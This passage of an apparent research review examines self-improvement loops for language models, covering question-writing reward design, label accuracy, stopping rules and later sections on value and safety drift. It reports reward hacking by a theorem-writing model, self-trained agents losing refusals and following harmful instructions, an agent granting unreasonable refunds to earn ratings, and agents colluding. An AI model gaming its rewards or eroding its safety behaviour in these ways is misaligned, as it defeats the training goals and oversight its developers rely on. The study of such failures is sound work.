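The researchers report the same divide with weaker rewards. Qwen models improved on mathematics and science even with rewards they generated themselves, but Llama models could not tolerate moderate label noise in any subject, and neither could Qwen models on graph puzzles. They attribute the difference to Qwen's pretraining data, which included much more mathematics. Wilson and colleagues found that votes and true labels gave the same initial update direction for Llama as well, so a good first update does not ensure that later training will be useful.

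Llama's answers remained more varied than Qwen's, so low diversity did not explain its results. Its reasoning was less faithful, as the steps often did not support the final answer, even when that answer was right. Rahman and colleagues addressed this by fine-tuning the 3B Llama base model on written-out reasoning before reinforcement learning. The model then improved with few examples, noisy labels and its own rewards, and extra pretraining on mathematics increased the gains. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same prompts did not work.

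## Loops that write their own questions

A question stops being useful to a voting loop once the model's answers to it all agree. To keep a supply of useful questions, a loop can write new ones as the model improves. The usual measure of a good question is how much the model's answers to it disagree, but badly posed questions also cause disagreement.

### Two roles from one model

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts without a problem set and uses two copies of the same base model, one as a question writer and the other as a solver. Each round trains the question writer against a frozen solver, then trains the solver on the new questions, using GRPO for both stages.

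To score a question *x*, the solver answers it ten times. Let $\hat p(x)$ be the share of the ten answers that match the majority pseudo-label. The question writer's reward is

$$r(x) = 1 - 2\left|\hat p(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

A question earns 1 if half the answers match, 0.6 if seven in ten do, and nothing if all ten do.

A repetition penalty discourages near-copies. It groups the questions in a batch by shared wording and reduces each question's reward by its group's share of the batch, to a minimum of zero. In a batch of 128, the penalty is 0.25 for a question in a group of 32 and less than 0.01 for a question unlike any other.

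After five gradient steps of this training, the question writer produces 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times, and a difficulty filter keeps the questions on which three to seven of the answers match the most common answer. The solver then trains on these questions for 15 gradient steps with the usual voting reward. The question writer also supplies its own answer to each question, but the loop doesn't use it.

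### Why a bad question can earn full marks

Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a result from earlier work. If the solver succeeds on a question with probability *p*, the variance of its reward, *p*(1 − *p*), sets a lower bound on how far the solver still is from the best policy. This variance is largest when *p* is one half. But $\hat p$ measures agreement rather than success. The table gives three possible outcomes for questions about divisors.

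| Question | Ten answers | Pseudo-label | Reward before penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many positive divisors does 360 have? | 24 five times, 18 three times, two others | 24, right | 1 |
| The same question, with a weaker solver | 18 five times, 24 four times, one other | 18, wrong | 1 |
| A number is the product of four primes. How many positive divisors does it have? | 16 five times, 12 three times, 8 twice | 16, but the question has no single answer | 1 |

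The last question is badly posed because the answer depends on whether any of the primes are equal. If it said "four different primes", the solver might answer 16 every time, and the question would get a reward of 0. Deleting "different" makes the question unanswerable and raises its reward to 1, so training can push the question writer towards leaving out conditions.

The difficulty filter offers partial protection by removing questions with very low agreement, which Huang and colleagues point out often indicates an ambiguous question or an unreliable pseudo-label. However, a question with two equally natural readings produces agreement of about one half, in the middle of the accepted range, so it passes the filter. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) similarly objects, in work on image tasks, that the reward measures the solver's confusion, which is weak evidence of whether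 a question would teach it to use tools.

### Results by round

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. The table tracks the 4B model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks and the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. Huang and colleagues estimated that accuracy by treating GPT-4o's answers as correct in one analysis and Gemini's in another. They also tried a version in which both roles shared one set of weights.

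| Qwen3-4B-Base (per cent) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average, two models | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Pseudo-labels right, judged by GPT-4o | – | 79.0 | 69.0 | 63.0 | – |
| Pseudo-labels right, judged by Gemini | – | 71.0 | 56.2 | 48.8 | 42.2 |
| Mathematics average, one model in both roles | 42.6 | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |
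| Pseudo-labels right, one model in both roles | – | 63.4 | 46.6 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

More than four-fifths of the gain came in the first round. Part of the total gain did not depend on training the question writer. In the paper's main comparison, whose averages differ slightly from those above, training a 4B solver on questions from an untrained writer raised its average from 42.6 to 45.0 per cent, while the full method raised it to 49.9. For the 8B model, questions from an untrained writer raised the average from 48.6 to 52.1, and the full method added only 1.6 points more.

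Models of every size that Huang and colleagues tested eventually got worse with more rounds. The 0.6B model peaked after the first round and the 4B model after the third, so greater size delayed the decline. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, also describe R-Zero as reaching an early plateau.

The cause could be wrong pseudo-labels, questions that repeat the same few kinds of problem, or questions that are hard in ways that teach the solver nothing.

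### Wrong labels

The fall in pseudo-label accuracy is the best documented of the three. Both annotators found it, but their estimates differed by 14 points by the third round, so the exact level is uncertain. The figures also combine two kinds of error. A pseudo-label counts as wrong if the solver made a mistake, but it can also count as wrong if the question has no right answer.

It is harder to show that wrong labels caused the decline. Huang and colleagues doubt that they were the main cause, because the 0.6B model peaked when 70.6 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4B model was still improving at 48.8 per cent. This comparison overstates the difference, because the 0.6B model got worse in its second round, when 53.4 per cent of the labels were right. The 4B model still improved with a slightly lower share of correct labels, but it may tolerate more noise because it is larger.

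A single threshold is unlikely, because the damage also depends on whether the errors cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues found for votes. The version with one model in both roles had less accurate labels in every round and started to decline two rounds earlier, which suggests that label accuracy matters. This evidence is weak, because sharing the weights may have harmed training in other ways.

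Removing the difficulty filter also lowered the 4B model's average from 49.1 to 47.4 per cent in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 per cent on three general reasoning benchmarks. The filter excludes easy questions as well as unreliable ones, so the loss cannot all be attributed to bad labels.

### Narrowing topics

The repetition penalty compares only the wording of questions, and only within one batch. A question writer can avoid it by rewording one problem, or by returning to a successful problem in a later round. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in R-Zero. Repetition rose within and between rounds during training, even though the penalty fell, which would normally indicate more variety.

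To detect reworded problems, the researchers had a separate model translate each question into a short Python program that solves it, using generic names for the objects. They then compared the programs using vectors produced by a second model. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits and one about cars and their wheels have similar vectors, because their programs solve the same equations.

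Their remedy stores questions from all earlier rounds. It penalises a new question for being close to any one of them and, separately, for being close to the average of them all. Without the second penalty, the question writer could keep filling small gaps between old questions in a crowded area. The solver also retrains on old questions, which make up 30 per cent of its data.

With this remedy, the 4B model averaged 50.7 per cent in mathematics after three rounds, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero, and 52.6 after five. The 8B model averaged 55.4 after three rounds, compared with 54.7 for R-Zero, and 56.5 after five. These gains may not be due only to wider topics, because the remedy may also have improved the labels. The old questions keep their original pseudo-labels, and R-Zero's early labels were much more accurate than its later ones.

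Huang and colleagues provide better evidence on repetition. When they removed only R-Zero's repetition penalty, the 4B model's mathematics average fell by 3.3 points. This shows that repeated questions hurt training, but not that they caused the decline in the fourth round.

### Fifteen rounds on a 4B model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds and looked for a signal that would predict the decline. They tracked reward variance, model entropy and two measures of text diversity. All four fluctuated, but none clearly predicted the decline.

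The paper first presents this run as R-Zero, but its appendix describes a simpler in-house loop that lacked R-Zero's selection and reward design and checked answers against the true ones. If the appendix is right, wrong labels cannot explain this loop's decline. It is also unclear how many of the questions the loop generated itself, because only the existing MATH questions come with true answers. A separate run of R-Zero peaked much later, at round 9.

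The researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems at five points in the run.

| Simpler loop, Qwen3-4B-Base | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 (per cent) | 41.6 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 38.3 | 28.9 |
| Pass@8 (per cent) | 73.8 | 74.6 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 55.6 |
| Different correct solutions per problem | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 1.41 |

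Wang and colleagues say in one passage that the decline began at round 9, and in another that accuracy fell from its peak at round 4. Round 9 cannot be right, because pass@1 was already 4.7 points below its peak by round 8. The variety of correct solutions fell along with accuracy, even though the measures of text diversity showed no clear trend.

The absolute scores call for some caution because the untrained 4B model scores 68 per cent on MATH in the paper's main results, far above the peak of this run. Random sampling and stricter matching of answers may explain part of the difference.

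### Measuring what a round adds

Wang and colleagues propose a different signal, which they call learnable information gain. After each round, they fine-tune Pythia-160M, a small language model, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how well it predicts the next round's text. Let $\ell_{t-1}(D)$ be the average negative log-probability per token that the small model from round *t* − 1 assigns to a dataset *D*. The gain is

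$$C_t = \ell_{t-1}(D_t) - \ell_{t-1}(D_{t-1}).$$

A positive gain means that the new round contains text the small model finds harder to predict than the old text. If the small model matched the previous round's distribution $p_{t-1}$ exactly, the gain would be

$$C_t = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1}),$$

where *H* is entropy per token. The formula follows because the cost of predicting the new text with the old distribution is the new text's entropy plus the KL divergence between the two.

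The gain can therefore be zero even when the texts have changed a lot. Suppose the previous round had four equally common texts of the same length, and the new round contains only one of them. The small model gives that text the same probability as before, so the gain is zero, although three-quarters of the variety has gone. The zero gain is still a good reason to stop. A more serious error is that a loop can keep its gain high by producing nonsense or needless complexity, which are also hard to predict.

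The stopping rule ends training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. In the simpler loop, the gain reached zero at round 3, and the rule stopped training at round 4, which was the best round. The researchers then applied the rule to five other methods on the same base model. These were STaR, R-Zero, R-Diverse, SPIN (which trains a model to prefer reference answers to its own) and Absolute Zero (which writes programming tasks and checks them by running code).

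| MATH accuracy in per cent (round) | Best round | Gain rule | Validation set | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler loop | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) | 28.9 (15) |
| STaR | 45.4 (9) | 44.9 (6) | 45.2 (8) | 36.4 (15) |
| SPIN | 47.6 (7) | 46.6 (6) | 47.6 (7) | 37.4 (15) |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3 (9) | 47.2 (7) | 48.1 (8) | 41.6 (15) |
| R-Zero | 48.7 (9) | 47.9 (8) | 48.6 (10) | 44.3 (15) |
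| R-Diverse | 49.9 (8) | 48.4 (7) | 49.6 (9) | 45.5 (15) |

On average, stopping by the rule gave accuracy 7.3 points higher than training to round 15 and 0.8 points lower than the best round. A validation set with known answers did as well or better every time, so the rule is mainly useful when no such set exists. The comparison didn't include a fixed limit of, say, six rounds, which might have done nearly as well because accuracy changed so little around the peak.

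R-Zero's peak at round 9 conflicts with the original experiments, where the same base model peaked after round 3. The studies used different benchmarks, and the amount of training per round may also have differed. A stopping rule that adapts to the current run has an advantage here over one taken from another paper.

The signal also came one round before the peak for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and for Qwen3-4B on the programming problems in MBPP. When a run switched from mathematics to programming, the signal came two rounds late until the researchers refitted the small model on the new task.

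Wang and colleagues also used the gain in training, giving more weight to unusual questions and answers. For the 4B model, the stopping rule raised the mathematics average more than the weighting did. The average was 50.2 per cent with neither change, 51.3 with the weighting alone, 52.5 with the stopping rule alone and 53.6 with both.

### False difficulty

Loops for formal mathematics can rule out wrong labels by using a language such as Lean, in which a program can check every proof. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* to study much longer runs than R-Zero's. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, and gave it 3,323 target theorems to prove.

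In each round, the question writer produces a related, simpler theorem for every target the solver has not yet proved. The solver then attempts each target and each new theorem eight times. The question writer's basic reward for a new theorem is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that prove it. The reward is zero if every attempt fails, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. A theorem proved once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, regardless of why it is hard.

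When Bailey and colleagues trained the question writer on this reward alone, it learned to exploit the reward. After about 4 million generated outputs, it began to write long theorems whose conclusions joined many statements with "or". Eventually, more than 80 per cent of its theorems had such an "or" in the conclusion, compared with less than 10 per cent of the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The solver could prove more of the new theorems than before, which gave it more training data, but the extra data did not lead to more proofs of the targets.

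This is reward hacking by the question writer, and it is the clearest evidence for false difficulty. The proofs were valid, so wrong labels were not a cause. But the theorems had also become more alike in form, so the experiment does not fully separate false difficulty from narrowing.

R-Zero offers only weak evidence of the same fault. Huang and colleagues tested the first-round solver on the questions from rounds 1, 2 and 3, and its accuracy, scored against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 59 to 53 to 47 per cent. They conclude that the questions became harder, but accuracy would also fall if more of the questions were badly posed.

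Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a "guide", a frozen copy of the original model that scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for simplicity. The loop multiplies this score by the basic reward. The guide gives zero to conclusions that join several unrelated statements with "or", so such theorems disappear partly by design. The researchers wrote the guide's instructions after noting flaws in the output of a long test run, which brought human judgement into the loop.

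The guide improved results at every stage, but only modestly. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved at least once and estimated where it would level off. The estimate was 67.1 per cent with the guide and 65.5 without it, and the uncertainty in such fits is about 1.1 points. Reward hacking wasted much of the later training but did not cancel the earlier gains, and the loop still did substantially better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

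Freezing the question writer prevented the hacking but worked less well than training it without a guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen writer produced, and fewer of them remained useful. Another version trained the question writer without a guide and without showing it the targets. This question writer produced many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Showing the question writer an unproved target therefore seems to have helped more than the guide did.

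The solver can also cause the question writer to fail. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, the solver's entropy collapsed, and it proved most theorems either every time or never. The question writer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the loop levelled off at the same point as CISPO training without any new theorems.

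## Changes in values and safety behaviour

Training can change what a model refuses, endorses or favours, as well as how well it performs a task. Value drift is an unintended change of this kind that builds up over the rounds of a loop. Some loops deliberately change a model's values by using written principles as the training signal. Most have another aim, such as better code, and do not include values in the reward.

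### One pass of constitutional training

*Constitutional AI* describes experiments at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often complied with dangerous requests. They gave it about 183,000 prompts intended to provoke harmful replies. The assistant replied to each prompt, then criticised and revised its reply four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

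The researchers scored each revision with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which reply people would choose. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. When the researchers read the replies, they found that the first revision removed most of the harm and that later improvements were harder to see. They caution that high preference scores are less reliable, so the later gains are uncertain. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for the largest models, asking for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well.

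In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, then used its score as the reward for reinforcement learning. Models trained for too long began to exploit this reward by responding too harshly to people who asked harmful questions, or by adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies.

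Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help, and so did limiting the judge's confidence. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its preferences were nearly always close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the trained model's replies became more extreme. Limiting each preference to between 40 and 60 per cent gave better results. In a standard preference model, the difference between two replies' scores is the log-odds of the preference, so a 99 per cent preference corresponds to a difference of 4.6 and a 60 per cent preference to 0.4. The limit therefore reduces how much the model can gain by making a reply more extreme.

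All four revisions happen before training, so the procedure includes only one pass of fine-tuning and one of reinforcement learning. If the procedure were repeated, the trained model would criticise, revise and perhaps judge the replies for the next round. Its interpretation of the principles could then change along with its replies, even if the wording of the principles stayed the same. Very little research directly measures what happens to a model's values over many such rounds.

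### The same method on an 8B model

Later researchers applied the method to smaller models and, in *Open Character Training* (2025), to an assistant's persona. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the harmlessness training on Llama 3 8B. After basic instruction training, the model criticised and revised its replies to harmful prompts, and Zhang fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the revised replies. Zhang then trained it with DPO on about 5,000 pairs of its own replies. GPT-4o, a much stronger outside model, chose the preferred reply in each pair.

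The share of harmful requests that succeeded on HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, fell from 71 to 42 per cent. The average score on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which each question has a follow-up, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of this loss was in the follow-ups, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28, so the model got noticeably worse at continuing a conversation. Its helpfulness in single answers changed little, with the score on opening questions falling from 6.84 to 6.63.

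Zhang also reports "model collapse", here meaning that the model ended some replies by repeating the same polite closing lines. Zhang traced the fault to revised replies in the training data that ended in strings of emojis, and suggested cleaning the data, but did not test this. The experiment had only one pass of training, so it can't show whether the fault would grow over repeated rounds. Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. Results from one model size are weak evidence for this, especially as Anthropic's larger models also had different data and training methods.

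### Safety after training on other tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after self-training unrelated to safety. Some, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, had trained with Absolute Zero on programming tasks they generated themselves. Another, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, had trained on planning tasks from a system called AgentGen. After training, all of them responded less safely to benchmarks of harmful or risky requests.

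The researchers ran Absolute Zero on two 7B models for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps to see how the decline developed. Safety fell gradually throughout the run, even though the self-written training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Some of the models were base models, released before the usual safety training, so the caution they lost must have come from pretraining.

The researchers also tested SEAgent, a 7B model that operates a computer and creates new tasks from its own recent failures. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out such instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

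After Absolute Zero training, a short course of safety training raised one 7B model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level. Both percentages are consistent with a test of 400 prompts, in which case the improvement would be 13 prompts. That is about one standard error for the difference between two independent samples, so the evidence that the safety training helped is weak.

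These experiments changed the models' weights, but they don't show that self-training is worse for safety than other kinds of training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that fine-tuning on entirely benign data can also weaken safety training. A fairer test would compare a self-trained model with one trained for just as long on programming tasks written by people.

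### Drift without new weights

An agent's behaviour can also change through its memory. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on software problems for three rounds and summarise useful strategies. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of harmful coding requests, compared with 99.4 per cent without them. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

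Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised refusals to 66.9 per cent. The weights had not changed, so removing the strategies would restore the original behaviour. If a model's weights have drifted, developers can restore its original behaviour only if they have kept an earlier copy.

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour abruptly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service rounds, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B behaved safely until round 60, when its safety declined. The researchers found that it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and that it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The logs support this explanation, but the size of the decline is uncertain because the researchers used only ten test queries at each point.

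Shao and colleagues also optimised an agent's workflow for 20 rounds without changing its weights. The selected workflow generated three solutions to a programming task and combined them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. In one example they examined, the combining step chose a working piece of malicious code over a harmless simulation because the working code was more detailed.

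Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied a still smaller change, in which only the history in the prompt grows. The title is their name for a shift from behaviour learned in training to behaviour that recent experience rewards. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave the model up to five rounds of easy problems before testing it on hard ones.

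| Hard problems (per cent) | Tool use, start | Tool use, after 5 rounds | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 24.8 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2 | 28.7 | 62.4 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3 | 17.2 | 59.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6 | 47.1 | 32.5 | 25.5 |

The penalty for using the tool was 0.5 units larger than for answering directly. A right answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one. The models were right to avoid the tool on easy problems, but they mistakenly kept avoiding it on hard ones.

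The accuracy figures are consistent with a test of 157 problems, which would give each figure a standard error of about 4 points. The original Qwen model's loss of accuracy could therefore be due to chance, but the losses of 13 and 14 points after DPO and GRPO are harder to attribute to chance. Those losses erased the 8 and 4 points that training had added, and both models ended slightly below the original one.

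In a second experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent otherwise, while the other agents' capital stayed the same. Colluding therefore increased an agent's capital on average only if it was more likely to succeed than fail. When four colluders were enough, 77 per cent of the original agents colluded, compared with 57 per cent after DPO training against collusion and 36 per cent after GRPO.

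Collusion increased over the rounds when it needed only two or four agents, even among the trained models. When it needed six or eight, early failures discouraged the agents from colluding, and collusion often fell to almost zero. The agents were responding to what had recently worked, so experience could either reinforce or undermine their training.

A third experiment, on bargaining, also shows that the effects of preference training can last. Over six rounds, the DPO-trained model mostly kept to its assigned role of pushing a value up or down, while the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini departed from theirs more and more often.

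### Bias and personality over repeated training

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked gender bias in a model trained repeatedly on its own output. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies, spread evenly over 28 occupations. In each of five further rounds, the latest model wrote a new set of biographies and then trained on them. It either continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography or wrote a new one after seeing three examples.

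The researchers then had the model choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician, for each real biography. Their main measure of bias, the opportunity gap, combines the squared differences between the model's success rates for men and women in each occupation. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

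| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Human text only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity gap, continuing biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Opportunity gap, new biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| MMLU (per cent), continuing biographies | 42.1 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| MMLU (per cent), new biographies | 42.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 24.6 |

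Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability clearly declines. The first round fits this, since the bias gap rose by about 3 points while MMLU changed little. But training on the human biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2, so some of the later rise may come from repeated training on biographies rather than synthetic text.

With newly written biographies, the gap returned almost to where it began, but this may reflect the model's declining ability to tell occupations apart rather than fairer treatment of men and women. By then, its MMLU score was no better than guessing, and its accuracy at choosing occupations had fallen from 80 to 72 per cent.

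*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Wang and colleagues found political bias can also grow in GPT-2 when it is trained repeatedly on its own text. Roe and colleagues tested seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". They trained a model on a small set of examples to give it one of these traits, then trained each later model on text from the one before. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first trained model.

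When each round of supervised fine-tuning restarted from the original model, traits mostly persisted or faded. In Qwen3-4B, superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 new ones per round, but with 26 starting examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round. The bliss trait stayed stable with 250 or 1,000 new examples per round. In another set of 270 runs, where models with 1 to 32 billion parameters wrote free-form documents, traits grew stronger in only 12.

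When fine-tuning did amplify a trait, the model's text usually became less coherent. One model scored near the maximum for superstitious optimism, but its output was mostly repeated lucky emojis. Developers would notice that well before release, but they could still miss smaller changes.

### Why preference training amplified traits

DPO, by contrast, often amplified traits such as superstitious optimism round after round until they reached an extreme. This happened in the main version, where each round continued training from the latest model, using that model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. When every round restarted from the original model instead, the amplification mostly disappeared.

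The DPO formula explains part of this. Let $d_t(y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$ measure how much more likely answer *y* has become since the start. If training reached the ideal solution, then apart from a constant for each question,

$$d_{t+1} = \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right) d_t$$

when training continues from the latest model. Anything that has become more common since the start becomes more common still, whether or not it makes the answers better. No judge is needed, because the pairs always favour the newer model.

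With restarts, the factor is 1/β instead of 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.1, a value Roe and colleagues used, the factors are 10 and 11, so the ideal solution predicts strong amplification in both cases. The restarted models did not show this, presumably because real training stops far short of the ideal solution. Each round moves the weights a limited distance, and these changes accumulate only if training continues from the latest model.

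This setup assumes the extreme case in which users always prefer the newest model's answers. But it resembles a remedy for fading training signals in self-rewarding loops, which takes rejected answers from the initial model so that they stay different from the chosen ones. If the current model gives better answers but has also picked up an unwanted trait, training on these pairs of answers may strengthen both the improvement and the trait.

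### How values shift when the goal is something else

The simplest explanation for the safety losses in self-trained models is forgetting. The same weights produce refusals and programs, so small changes that improve programming can weaken refusals, and a loop that trains only on programs does nothing to correct this. Mixing safety examples into every round would keep training the model to refuse, much as Anthropic included helpful answers to protect its model's usefulness.

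A narrow objective can also reward unsafe behaviour directly. *Constitutional AI* reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning only to be helpful became more harmful as training went on, probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous tasks. The workflow that favoured detailed solutions had the same problem. In both cases, more complete answers earned a higher reward, even if the request was harmful.

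A third possibility is a judge that shares the model's leanings. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers express a particular opinion. The model writes two answers to every question, the judge picks one, and the next model imitates the chosen answers. If only one of the two answers expresses the opinion, the judge picks that answer 55 per cent of the time. The share in the next round is then

$$p + 0.1\,p(1-p).$$

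An opinion that appears in 30 per cent of answers at the start appears in 54 per cent after ten rounds, but the judge's preference for it is so small that a routine check could miss it. With 100 pairs of answers, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a result of 55 per cent would be hard to distinguish from chance. The judge's scores cannot reveal the problem either, because the answers are improving by the judge's standards. The self-refinement experiments showed that models tend to overrate their own work, but this is not direct evidence that a loop amplifies political or moral opinions in this way.

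Traits can also pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated training data, an effect known as subliminal learning. Roe and colleagues cite work by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which beliefs passed through data that never mentioned them. Removing answers that state an unwanted opinion may therefore not remove the opinion. This matters for self-improvement because nearly all the training data come from an earlier version of the model. Subliminal learning could explain how a trait survives from round to round, but it doesn't by itself explain how a trait would grow. In the fine-tuning experiments of Roe and colleagues, even openly expressed traits rarely grew.

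Reward hacking in a self-improvement loop could also damage a model's behaviour outside the skill the loop was meant to improve. Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on its rewards in coding tasks and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to coding. After safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

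### Which training data change values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through ordinary post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

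Supervised fine-tuning often moved the models quickly towards the opinions in its data. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, contained mostly neutral answers on these topics. Training a 3B Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, leaned towards support and raised the same model's support by 15 points.

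Bhatia and colleagues report that later training on two standard sets of human and AI preferences changed values little overall. The preferred and rejected answers in these sets mostly expressed similar opinions, so the models had little to learn from the difference. Some changes were larger. On climate change, support rose by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, and by 20 points with PPO, a reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty.

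The choice of algorithm mattered more when the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training the 3B Llama model to prefer supportive answers about immigration raised its support by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO, but had no effect with PPO. The KL penalty seems to explain the PPO result, since weakening it allowed larger changes.

Differences in the training data explain why these findings seem to contradict those of Roe and colleagues, who saw little amplification from supervised fine-tuning and a lot from DPO. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned on data that contained outside opinions, while a model's own answers contain no new opinions for it to learn. In the DPO experiments of Roe and colleagues, the preferred and rejected answers differed in the trait itself, as they did in the opposing pairs. Developers of a loop could therefore compare the opinions in its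 preferred and rejected answers before each round, when an imbalance is still easy to remove.

### Measuring drift

Low violation counts can be misleading about a model's values. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds. Each new prompt contained feedback on the previous answer, including a list of any rules it had broken. The procedure, as described, does not update the weights. The table shows how average answer quality changed and how often the answers broke the rules.

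| Task | Quality, start | Quality, end | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 170 |

The programming rules covered requirements that a program can check, such as valid syntax and permitted imports. The zero violation counts show that revision did not break formal rules, but they are not evidence of whether the model's values changed. In the truthfulness tasks, more than half of the violations were fabrications, and over a quarter were cases of overconfidence.

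The system also uses a "goal drift index" to measure how far an answer has moved from the first version:

$$0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}.$$

The first term compares numerical representations of the two answers, and the second tracks how the distribution of those representations changes. The other terms compare format and word frequencies. Such an index measures changes in text, which may have little to do with goals. Replacing a wrong program with a correct one can change nearly every line, but adding "not" to "you should report it" reverses the advice with one word.

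Sahoo and colleagues did not run the loop without monitoring, so it is unclear whether their safeguards prevented any drift. They also give the share of tasks that converged as 91.5 per cent in one passage and 27.5 per cent in another, although both passages refer to 173 of the 189 tasks.

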